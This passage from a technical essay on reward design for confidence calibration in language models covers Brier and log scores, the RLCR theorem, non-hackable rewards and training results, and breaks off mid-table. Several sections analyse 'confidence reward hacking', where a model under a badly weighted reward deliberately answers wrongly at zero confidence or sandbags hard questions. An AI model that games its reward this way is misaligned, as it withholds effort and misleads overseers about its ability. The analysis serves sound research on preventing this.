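Kerbel's guessing account, which compares credences with coins of known bias, offers a way to keep Schervish's mathematics without the practical stakes. If the coin's chance of heads is t, the loss from wrongly choosing the coin is 1 − t and the loss from wrongly choosing the proposition is t. These losses are the same as in the umbrella problem but are measured in correct guesses instead of utility, so the account needs no preferences.

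The result still depends on the choice of coins. An even spread of chances, which gives half the Brier score, is less neutral than it sounds, because the examiner could instead spread the coins evenly over log odds, so that the step from 1:1 to 2:1 gets the same weight as the step from 2:1 to 4:1. The weight is then 1/(t(1 − t)), and the result is the log score.

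## What theory says about rewarding answers and confidence together

A weather forecaster whose pay falls as their Brier score rises earns the most on average by stating their honest probability of rain. Doubling the penalty or adding a $5 bonus whenever it rains wouldn't change this. The forecaster can't make it rain, so the bonus adds the same expected amount whatever probability they report.

A language model that states its confidence in its own answer can change its probability of being correct by giving a different answer. A bonus for correct answers therefore encourages it to find better ones. But a larger penalty for inaccurate confidence can encourage it to give an answer it knows is wrong, because that outcome is the easiest to predict. For example, a model that answers an algebra question with "banana" and states a confidence of 0 gets a perfect Brier score.

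Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, or adding a fixed amount for every response, still doesn't change which behaviour is best. The relative weight of the answer and confidence rewards does matter, because it determines how much inaccuracy in stated confidence one correct answer can offset.

The same problem arises for any forecaster with influence over events. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models forecasts that change the probability of what they predict, and shows that strictly proper rules fail to deter forecasters from manipulating the outcome. An honest forecaster expects a Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.09 for a chance of 0.1, so a forecaster who can push the chance from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers their expected loss by doing so. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) uses the term "principal-aligned" for scoring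 rules that encourage actions the designer wants.

Adding a bonus to a scoring rule keeps honest confidence optimal only if the bonus depends on the outcome and not on the stated number. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies forecasters who also gain when a high report wins approval. Suppose approval is worth 0.04 and the forecaster's penalty is the Brier score. Someone with a credence of 0.6 who reports 0.8 adds (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 to their expected penalty, which equals the value of approval. A client who wants to approve everyone with a credence of at least 0.6 should therefore set the bar at 0.8. People between 0.6 and 0.8 will exaggerate to reach it, but people below 0.6 won't, because the added penalty would exceed the value of approval. The client approves the right people but can no longer take their reports as honest. The rewards in the rest of this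 section avoid that problem because they are proper for any fixed answer.

### How much the Brier score can weigh

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model also loses k times the Brier score of its stated confidence. If its answer is correct with probability p and it states p honestly, its expected Brier loss is again p(1 − p), so its expected reward is

p − k·p(1 − p).

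An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if its stated confidence is 0. The table compares this reward with those for honest attempts at several levels of p. The last column uses the log score, with a weight of 1, instead of the Brier score.

| Chance of being correct | Brier, k = 1/3 | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Log, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
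| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With k = 1, a model whose best answer has a 0.3 chance of being correct gets an expected reward of 0.09 for giving it with a stated confidence of 0.3. This is better than the 0 it would get for a wrong answer with zero confidence. With k = 2, the expected reward for its best answer is −0.12, so answering wrongly on purpose earns more. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. Refusing to answer has the same effect if the grader marks the refusal wrong.

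To prevent hacking at every level of ability, a reward must meet the best-effort condition: a model with honest confidence always expects more from an answer that is more likely to be correct. The slope of the expected reward with respect to p is

1 − k + 2kp.

The slope of the expected reward is smallest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − k. The expected reward therefore rises throughout as p goes from 0 to 1 if k is at most 1, but falls at first if k is larger.

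With k = 2, the expected reward falls as p rises to 0.25, then increases and returns to 0 at p = 0.5. A model that can only choose between answers with 0.2 and 0.1 chances of being correct will choose the worse one, because the reward is still falling over that range. If the model can also give an answer that is certain to be wrong, it will do so whenever its best answer has less than a 0.5 chance of being correct. In general, this threshold is (k − 1)/k, so it is 0.25 for k = 4/3 and 0.9 for k = 10.

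Tan and colleagues note that a model can lower its chance of success, p, to any level below its best by answering properly some of the time and writing gibberish otherwise. Because the expected reward is a convex function of p, this never earns more than the better of the two extremes, always answering properly or always writing gibberish. In theory, then, a badly weighted reward should produce answers that are sure to be wrong on hard questions and full effort on easy ones, which could be difficult to spot if overall accuracy is still rising.

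The log score is harder to combine with a reward for correct answers. With a weight of 1, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). As p rises from 0, this falls until p is about 0.27 and stays below 0 until p is about 0.648. A model with a 60% chance of being correct would therefore do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state zero confidence, for a reward of 0.

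Lowering the weight of the log score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With weight k, the slope of the expected reward is 1 − k ln((1 − p)/p), and the logarithm grows without limit as p approaches 0. At k = 0.1, the expected reward falls as p rises only when p is below about one in 22,000. Few designers would worry about that, and they can remove even this case by setting a floor on the stated confidence. If confidence must stay between 1% and 99%, the largest safe weight is 1/ln 99, or about 0.22. At that weight, a wrong answer at 99% confidence loses almost exactly as much reward as a correct answer gains, whereas at a weight of 1 it loses more than four correct answers gain.

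### The RLCR theorem

Damani and colleagues use k = 1 in their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A correct answer earns 1, and the model loses the Brier score of its stated confidence. Their theorem has two parts:

1. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is correct.
2. Among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

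Both parts follow from a short calculation. If an answer is correct with probability p and the model states q, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The choice of q affects only the second term, (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be correct. The best response is therefore the answer most likely to be correct, stated with q equal to p, and misstating the confidence cannot make up for choosing a less likely answer.

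Damani and colleagues add that an answer is either right or wrong once the model has written it, so p must be the probability that the answer is correct as judged by a predictor with limited information and computing power. The theorem establishes what would earn such a predictor the most reward, but not that training will produce it.

The theorem also concerns only the order of the rewards, and setting k = 1 changes their sizes considerably. Under the usual reward for correctness, raising the chance of success by 0.1 always adds 0.1 to the expected reward. Under RLCR, raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 adds only 0.02, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 0.18. The incentive to improve on very hard questions is therefore still positive but much weaker than under the usual reward.

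*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) suggests that k = 1 could make learning sensitive to the training data, because the lowest reward for a correct answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one. Both are 0, at a confidence of 0. The paper therefore tries k = 1/3, under which every correct answer earns at least 2/3 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. It also tries a reward that gives every correct answer at least 1.

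### Why a bounded score is not enough

Damani and colleagues extend the theorem to other scoring rules. Let a correct answer earn λ, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the losses for stating p when the answer is right and when it is wrong. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

W(p) = λp − p·S(p, 1) − (1 − p)·S(p, 0).

Its slope has one part that comes from the changing chance of success and another that comes from the changing report. The second part is zero, because a proper rule makes the expected loss flat at the honest report. This leaves

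W′(p) = λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0).

So the expected reward never falls if, and only if, S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most λ for every p. The scoring rule may penalize a correct answer more than a wrong one at the same stated confidence, but by no more than the reward for being correct. The difference is largest at low confidence. For the Brier score it is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. The largest difference for the spherical score, as defined at the start, is also 1, so the same limit applies to its weight. For the log score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit.

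Damani and colleagues sometimes summarize this result as applying to any bounded proper rule, meaning one whose losses have a maximum. Boundedness guarantees that some λ is large enough, but not that λ = 1 is. For example, twice the Brier score is bounded and proper, but it fails when a correct answer earns 1, as the k = 2 column showed.

An unbounded scoring rule can also pass. In an example from Pruss's work on proper rules, the loss at confidence x is 1 − x when the proposition is true and −ln(1 − x) − x when it is false. The loss for a confident error has no limit, but S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is 1 + ln(1 − p), which never exceeds 1. Only a penalty on correct answers can make a deliberate error attractive. A severe penalty on confident errors doesn't have this effect, because a model that errs on purpose can avoid the penalty by stating a confidence of 0.

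A simpler safeguard would be to keep the score too small to change which answer is best. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) takes this approach for advisers whose forecasts guide a choice between actions. If the expected utilities of any two actions differ by at least some known amount, a proper score smaller than that amount can reward honest forecasts without changing the recommended action. For a language model, this would give the score almost no weight, because two answers can be almost equally likely to be correct. RLCR can give the score much more weight because answers with similar chances of being correct also have similar expected Brier losses. If the chances are p and r, the expected losses differ by |p − r| × |1 − p − r|, which is never more than |p − r|, so the gain from the better answer is always at least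 as large as any extra Brier loss.

### Rewards that depend on confidence in other ways

So far, the reward for being correct has been a constant minus a penalty. Tan and colleagues consider a more general reward that pays f(c) for a correct answer stated with confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. They assume that both functions are smooth enough to have continuous slopes. They call a reward non-hackable if it satisfies three requirements:

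1. The reward for a correct answer rises with confidence, and the reward for a wrong answer falls.
2. Honest confidence has the highest expected reward.
3. The best-effort condition holds.

Strict non-hackability requires each quantity to rise or fall, and honest confidence to be the only optimum. The weak version also allows flat stretches and ties. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of confidence, is weakly but not strictly non-hackable, because it gives no reason to prefer honest confidence.

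Their main theorem reduces these requirements to conditions that are easy to check. A reward is weakly non-hackable exactly when

f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c ≥ 0 for every c between 0 and 1, and f(0) ≥ g(0).

Here f(0) and g(0) are the values that the rewards approach as confidence goes to 0. If the common ratio is always positive, the reward is strictly non-hackable.

The first condition underlies Schervish's representation, written here for rewards instead of losses. The common ratio, m, is the weight on decision thresholds. If a model has probability p of being correct and states confidence c, its expected reward changes with c at the rate (p − c)m(c). When m is never negative, the expected reward can't fall as c increases toward p or rise as c increases past p. If m were negative near p, the honest report, c = p, would be a local minimum.

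For best effort, let W(c) = cf(c) + (1 − c)g(c) be the expected reward for an honest model. Its slope is

W′(c) = f(c) − g(c) + cf′(c) + (1 − c)g′(c).

The first condition makes the last two terms cancel, so W′(c) = f(c) − g(c). This difference can't decrease as confidence rises, since f never falls and g never rises. So if it is at least zero at c = 0, it is at least zero everywhere. If it is negative at c = 0, more effort reduces the expected reward for some hard questions.

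If a rule is proper, the only remaining condition is that a correct answer with zero confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer with zero confidence, or f(0) ≥ g(0). For the Brier reward with weight k, f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is 0, so the condition requires k ≤ 1. The log score fails because f(0) is minus infinity. The Brier score alone, without a reward for correctness, also fails because f(0) is −1 and g(0) is 0.

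Tan and colleagues prove that the requirement about rising and falling rewards follows from propriety, so it is redundant. It is still useful when a model must choose from a fixed list of confidences, such as whole percentages, because it makes the best choice one of the two listed values on either side of the true probability. Rounding therefore has only a small effect.

### Building rewards from abstention thresholds

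A different approach starts with a quiz that allows people to decline to answer. In a version that Kalai and colleagues proposed for language models, a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With a chance p of being correct, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is positive when p exceeds t. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

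Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, turn this quiz into a score for stated confidence. A model gives an answer and a confidence c. Someone with threshold t uses the answer if c is at least t and otherwise abstains. The score averages the results over all thresholds. Let w(t) be the weight on each threshold. Since abstaining earns nothing, only thresholds up to c contribute:

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

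g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt.

The slope of the expected reward with respect to c is w(c)(p − c)/(1 − c). For any positive weight, the slope is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above p, so honest confidence is best. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues prove this but don't ask whether a model might choose a worse answer. Tan and colleagues show that doing so wouldn't raise its expected reward. Both integrals are 0 at zero confidence, so f(0) = g(0) and the best-effort condition holds. A deliberate error with a confidence of 0 is equivalent to abstaining for everyone, and an honest answer does at least as well on average because people use it only when the stated confidence reaches their threshold.

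RLCR is one member of this family. Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives

f(c) = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²,

which are the RLCR rewards for correct and wrong answers. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues instead use w(t) = 1 as their default, which gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. This is the reward that results from paying 1 for a correct answer and subtracting Pruss's unbounded loss. Tan and colleagues call it the Brier-log hybrid, because it is close to half the RLCR reward at low confidence and penalizes errors much as the log score does near certainty.

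As with Kerbel's coins, the effect of weighting every threshold equally depends on the units, in this case those of the quiz scores. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. These are the original quiz's scores multiplied by 1 − t, so it is still best to answer when p exceeds t. But the difference between the scores for a correct and a wrong answer is now 1 at every threshold, while in the original quiz it is 2 at a threshold of 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. Averaging the new scores evenly over thresholds gives half the RLCR reward instead of the hybrid.

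*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the penalty t/(1 − t), but rescales the quiz so that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. The stakes are then 2 at every threshold, and averaging evenly over thresholds gives exactly the RLCR reward. Putting more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 gives a log reward with limits on the stated confidence. The log reward's weight relative to the reward for correctness is the largest that the best-effort condition allows.

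Wu, Liu and colleagues present this method as a way to avoid tuning the balance between accuracy and calibration. It guarantees a safe balance, but the designer must still choose how common each threshold is and how much is at stake there. Two research groups treated all thresholds as equally common but arrived at different rewards because they assigned different stakes.

Much of this mathematics is older than language models. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, wanted students to state probabilities for the possible answers to a test question, and looked for scoring systems that we would now call strictly proper. For questions with two possible answers, they derived the exact condition for such a system and a method for generating practically endless examples. Tan and colleagues point out that the resulting formulas differ from the threshold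 integrals only in where the integral for wrong answers begins.

That difference determines best effort. Moving the starting point of an integral adds a constant to the reward for wrong answers. This has no effect on a student who assigns probabilities to a printed list of answers, but it can change the behaviour of a model that writes its own answer. Shuford and colleagues considered giving the student a constant bonus if the correct answer is among those the student offers, and they proposed a truncated log score, but their general formula doesn't guarantee best effort.

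### Rules that favour caution or boldness

Even under a strictly proper rule, overstating confidence can reduce the expected reward more or less than understating it by the same amount. The table shows how much expected reward a model loses by stating 0.9 or 0.5 when its true chance of being correct is 0.7. Tan and colleagues designed the Overconfidence-4 and Underconfidence-4 rewards, in which the number controls how unequal the two losses are.

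| Reward | Cost of stating 0.9 | Cost of stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

All four rewards give 1 for a correct answer with full confidence and 0 for a wrong answer with zero confidence, and all four are strictly non-hackable. They differ in how the stakes change with the threshold, the confidence a person requires before using an answer. Overstating 0.7 as 0.9 leads people with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9 to use an answer they should ignore. Understating it as 0.5 leads people with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7 to ignore an answer they should use. Under the hybrid, the stakes rise with the threshold, so overstating by 0.2 lowers the expected reward more than understating by 0.2. The stakes are constant under RLCR and fall under Overconfidence-4.

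Tan and colleagues arrange these rewards on a spectrum, with RLCR between the Overconfidence and Underconfidence families. Increasing the number in an Overconfidence reward brings that reward closer to the ordinary reward for correctness, which doesn't penalize overconfidence, while increasing the number in an Underconfidence reward brings that reward closer to the hybrid.

Being unsure of its true chance of success, p, doesn't by itself give a model an incentive to err in the direction that loses less reward, because the expected reward for any stated confidence is linear in p. A model that thinks its chance is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8 should state 0.7 under every reward in the table. It can have that incentive if it can't control its output precisely. Suppose the number it writes always lands 0.1 above or below the one it aims for, with equal probability. If its true chance is 0.7,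 it should still aim for 0.7 under RLCR, but for about 0.67 under the hybrid.

Some designers may want a model to decline hard questions instead of guessing. Tan and colleagues make the best-effort condition hold only above a chosen probability by subtracting one constant from the reward for correct answers and another from the reward for wrong ones. Applying this to RLCR with a chosen probability of 0.25 gives the same incentives as the Brier reward with k = 2. The expected reward starts to rise when the model's chance of being correct reaches 0.25, but a model that can abstain at zero confidence does better by abstaining until that chance reaches 0.5. Limiting abstention to chances below 0.25 requires k = 4/3. Even then, the reward doesn't distinguish between "I don't know" and a deliberate falsehood if the grader marks both wrong.

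### Choosing the exchange rate

For any k above 0 and up to 1, the ideal response under the Brier reward is the same: the answer most likely to be correct, with an honest confidence. The threshold quiz offers one way to interpret the choice within that range. The reward for correct answers can be written as

1 − k(1 − c)² = (1 − k) × 1 + k × [1 − (1 − c)²],

and the reward for wrong ones as

−kc² = (1 − k) × 0 + k × (−c²).

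This mixes the ordinary reward for correctness, weighted 1 − k, with RLCR, weighted k. The ordinary reward is the quiz score of someone with a threshold of 0, who uses every answer however low its confidence. Setting k = 1/3 therefore gives two-thirds of the weight to people who ignore the stated confidence and one-third to people who rely on it. That seems a sensible way to choose k if a developer knows how people will use the model, but the theorems don't supply this information.

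The choice of the weight k on the Brier score matters whenever a model falls short of the ideal. Halver, the invented model that halved its confidences, gets 70% of its answers right with an average Brier score of 0.30. Suppose another model gets 66% right with an average Brier score of 0.20. Their average rewards are 0.70 − 0.30k and 0.66 − 0.20k, so Halver earns more if k is below 0.4 and the other model earns more if k is above 0.4. Some weights on each side of 0.4 satisfy the best-effort condition.

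The form of the scoring rule can matter as much as its weight. In an example from Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, two models answer the same four questions, both getting the first two right and the last two wrong. The first states confidences of 0.90, 0.01, 0.10 and 0.10, and the second states 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.99. The models have the same average Brier score and the same average log score, because both rules penalize 1% confidence in a correct answer as much as 99% confidence in a wrong one. No choice of k can therefore distinguish the models under either rule. Under the hybrid, the first model averages 0.22 and the second −0.46.

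## Training experiments that score confidence alone

Researchers can avoid choosing the weight k by fixing the model's answers before training its stated confidence. The model then can't change whether an answer is correct, so under a proper scoring rule it gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes, whatever the weight.

Two methods score confidence alone. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) computes a Brier score from the probabilities of all the numbers a model might state. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model state one number and uses that number's log score as the reward.

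### ConfTuner

Language models write text in units called tokens, and before writing each one they compute a probability for every token in their vocabulary. ConfTuner asks for a short answer followed by a line such as "Confidence: 80%", and then trains the model in four steps:

1. The model answers a training question, and a checker marks the answer right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0).
2. At the point where the number comes next, a program reads the model's scores for the tokens 0 to 100. It ignores all other tokens and converts these scores into probabilities q₀ to q₁₀₀ that add up to 1.
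3. The program works out the Brier score that each number would receive and averages these scores using the probabilities. The result is the tokenized Brier score, Σ qᵢ(y − i/100)².
4. An update to the model's weights lowers this average.

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model has a 0.9 chance of writing a confidence of 90 and a 0.1 chance of writing 20. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.733, and shifting probability from 90 to 20 reduces it. The method requires only a record of whether the answer was right. Earlier supervised fine-tuning methods, which train a model on prepared examples, needed a target confidence for each question, often estimated from many sampled answers.

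To see why the loss is proper, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected loss is then

p(1 − p) + Σ qᵢ(i/100 − p)².

The model's stated confidence can't affect the first term. The second term is an average squared distance from p, so it is smallest when all the probability is on the listed number nearest to p. If p is 0.667, the model should always write 67. The qᵢ are the probabilities of writing each number, not the confidences stated, so a well-trained model can be almost certain to write "67".

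Li and colleagues trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from Wikipedia. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. Training took about four minutes on four graphics processors. The Llama model also needed an ordinary text-prediction loss, because without it the model sometimes omitted the confidence or repeated itself. The other two models stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 9.

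The table compares each model before and after training. "Other" is my average over four datasets the models were not trained on, covering school mathematics, trivia, multi-step reasoning and common misconceptions.

| Model | Questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 36.2 → 33.2 |
| Llama | Other | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 | 65.6 → 63.6 |
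| Qwen | HotpotQA | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 29.0 → 28.6 |
| Qwen | Other | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 | 63.7 → 63.0 |
| Ministral | HotpotQA | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 31.6 → 30.4 |
| Ministral | Other | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 | 59.5 → 59.1 |

Calibration improved in every row, but Qwen remained badly overconfident even on HotpotQA. The baselines included two earlier training methods, SaySelf and LACIE, and averaging the confidences from three prompts. LACIE was the best of these for Llama, with an average ECE of 0.24 over all five datasets, compared with 0.11 for ConfTuner. On the multi-step reasoning questions, however, averaging three prompts gave Qwen a lower ECE than ConfTuner did (0.12 compared with 0.18).

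Calibration also depended on the training questions. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on school mathematics instead, its ECE on mathematics fell from 0.13 to 0.08, but its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 rather than 0.04.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, independently tested ConfTuner on Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons at length before answering. They trained the model once, on trivia questions. On three other question sets, ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.13 and AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.82, while accuracy stayed at 25.8%. They also fitted a correction curve to the original model's stated confidence. This reduced ECE only to 0.27 and, as a rescaling, couldn't improve the ranking of answers, so training on the score had done more than lower the numbers.

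The same test showed that scoring only the final number can leave a response with two conflicting confidences. About 22% of responses also stated a confidence in the reasoning. In 28% of these, ConfTuner's final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% for the original model.

### Rewarding Doubt

Bani-Harouni and colleagues have the model write an answer, add that answer to the prompt as fixed text, and then have the model state its confidence from 0 to 10. They divide this number by 10 to get a probability, which they limit to between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid infinite penalties. The reward is the log score of this probability with its sign reversed, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO then makes numbers with higher rewards more likely.

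Even with this limit, a wrong answer scores much lower at 10 than at 9. Before rescaling, it gets −6.9 at 10 and −2.3 at 9, while a correct answer scores only about 0.1 higher at 10. Stating 10 therefore earns a higher expected reward than stating 9 only if the answer has more than about a 97.8% chance of being right. Under a Brier score, the cut-off would be 95%, halfway between 90% and 100%.

The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA. The table shows results on that dataset and on two multiple-choice question sets that weren't used in training.

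| Questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 63.1 → 63.1 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 50.7 → 51.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 68.6 → 71.6 |

On commonsense questions, the model's confidence became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones but no better calibrated. The improvement on TriviaQA also appeared in four other models, though less completely in some. After training, ECE ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 and AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91.

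The strongest baseline was a probe, a small separate network trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. On TriviaQA, it matched Rewarding Doubt's calibration with an ECE of 0.02, and its AUROC was 0.82. On MedQA, its ECE was 0.21 and its AUROC only 0.55. Training the model to state its own confidence carried over better than training a probe, at least from trivia to medicine.

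### Whether training can change the answers

Neither ConfTuner nor Rewarding Doubt rewards a model for choosing a different answer. ConfTuner's score depends on the probabilities of the confidence tokens and treats the answer's correctness as given. Rewarding Doubt rewards only the confidence tokens. Under either method, a wrong answer stated with zero confidence gets a perfect score, but the update makes the zero more likely, not the wrong answer.

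Training only the confidence can still change the answers, because the same weights produce both. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 15 model-dataset pairs in ConfTuner, by up to 5.7 percentage points. Across the five models trained on TriviaQA with Rewarding Doubt, the change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 1.4. These changes look like side effects of updating shared weights, since the training doesn't reward the model for giving answers whose correctness is easy to predict.

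An earlier method, *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), did not protect against deliberate errors. It first fine-tuned a model on confidences estimated from 100 sampled responses per question, along with written explanations of the model's uncertainty. It then used reinforcement learning on whole responses, including the answers, with a reward of 1 minus twice the Brier score. Under this reward, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.52, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence receives 1.

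Their model, Mistral-7B, doesn't seem to have exploited this. The reinforcement stage lowered accuracy by about one point on each of three datasets and raised it on three others. But training lasted only about an hour, and accuracy can collapse when a reward that scores only confidence also trains the answers.

SaySelf's calibration figures are not comparable with the others, because Xu and colleagues use the name ECE for the absolute-value score, which is the average gap between each answer's confidence and its outcome. Sorter, the invented model with perfect calibration, would get 0.34 on this measure, close to SaySelf's 0.36 on HotpotQA.

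### Differentiating a score or sampling it

Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue for reinforcement learning because no one can observe the true probability that an answer is correct, so supervised training would need an artificial target. ConfTuner shows that supervised training can work without one. A proper score can be computed from the outcome, without knowing the true probability, and ordinary fine-tuning can lower that score directly if it is a smooth function of the model's probabilities.

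The two approaches are closely related. Wang and colleagues derive the gradient of the expected Brier reward when a model chooses from a fixed list of confidences. Let πᵢ be the probability of stating the i-th number, uᵢ its expected reward, and J the average reward over all the numbers. Raising the model's raw score for the i-th number changes J at the rate

πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

J is the negative of ConfTuner's expected loss, so ConfTuner uses this gradient for every number at once. Reinforcement learning with a Brier reward estimates the gradient from the numbers the model states.

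Suppose a model's answers are right 30% of the time, and it states 90% confidence with probability 0.99 and 30% with probability 0.01. Stating 30% has an expected reward of −0.21, compared with −0.57 for stating 90%. But the gradient toward stating 30% is only about 0.004, compared with 0.09 if the model stated both equally often. Direct training makes this small correction at every step, whereas 92% of groups of eight sampled responses contain no response that states 30%.

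Direct training is also fast. ConfTuner took minutes, whereas each Rewarding Doubt run took seven days on one GPU, although the runs used different data and neither paper compares the methods directly. But ConfTuner can average over every possible confidence only because each is a single token. If a model reasons in text before stating a number, there are too many possible texts to average over, so training the reasoning with the score requires sampling.

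A more exact equivalence holds when a model chooses from listed options and its probability for an option serves as its confidence in that option. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, discuss it in designing small models that route court communications to the right department. The model samples option a with probability p(a) and receives 1 if it is right, or 0 if it is wrong, minus p(a). Let c(a) be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Since ∇ log p(a) = ∇p(a)/p(a), the expected update is

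Σ p(a)[c(a) − p(a)]∇ log p(a) = Σ [c(a) − p(a)]∇p(a)

= −½ ∇ Σ [p(a) − c(a)]².

The last sum is the Brier score over all the options. Because of the minus sign, the update lowers this score, at half the rate of its full gradient. For example, if two options have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and the second is right, the update to the first option's raw score is −0.21 when the model samples the first option and −0.49 when it samples the second. The average is −0.294. Differentiating half the Brier score gives an update of −0.294 every time.

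Antunes and colleagues know the right option for each of their training examples, so they differentiate the score. Sampling is useful when the outcome is known only for the chosen option. For instance, sending a document to one department may show that the department was the wrong one without showing which was right.

This result applies to probabilities over listed options, not to confidence written in text. A model may have a 99% chance of writing "70%", so the probability of the text is not the confidence it expresses. Replacing p(a) with the written number doesn't work either, because for a fixed answer, a reward of correctness (1 or 0) minus stated confidence is always highest at zero confidence.

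### Honest confidence without an exchange rate

These experiments show that models can learn to state more accurate confidence from right-or-wrong outcomes alone, and that some of the improvement carries over to new kinds of questions. They don't establish that the stated confidence reflects a model's own beliefs. Li and colleagues also trained Llama to state confidence in answers written by GPT-4o, a larger model. Llama's confidence had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own. A model can evidently learn to judge how likely an answer is to be right when it didn't write the answer, and it may judge its own answers the same way.

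The experiments provide much less evidence about the trade-off between confidence and correct answers. With the answers fixed, the weight on the score doesn't affect which stated confidence is best, so the results can't show how many correct answers should offset a confident error. Rewarding Doubt's accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63.1%, but the method was designed to leave the answers unchanged. The result therefore doesn't show that calibration can improve without lowering accuracy when a model learns both together.

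A developer can use that separation by first training a model to answer correctly and then training it to state its confidence. Wang and colleagues use Rewarding Doubt as the second stage, after reinforcement learning for correctness. The developer then never has to choose how much weight to give the confidence score relative to correctness, but training on that score can't change how the model reasons about its answers.

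## Training experiments that reward correctness and confidence together

Damani and colleagues applied their RLCR reward, correctness minus the Brier score, to everything the model writes instead of training confidence separately. In theory, this reward favours the best answer with honest confidence, but the model might still not learn to respond this way, or might become less accurate during training.

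### RLCR on HotpotQA

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, to reason, give an answer, analyze what might be wrong with the answer, and then state a confidence between 0 and 1. They used the GRPO algorithm, with 32 responses to each question.

The training set had 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third lacked one, and a third lacked both, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The 1,000 test questions all came with both needed paragraphs.

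One baseline was the same model trained only for correctness. Another added a classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict from the first model's reasoning whether its answer was right. In the table, "other tasks" is an average over six datasets of trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Other tasks accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
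|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
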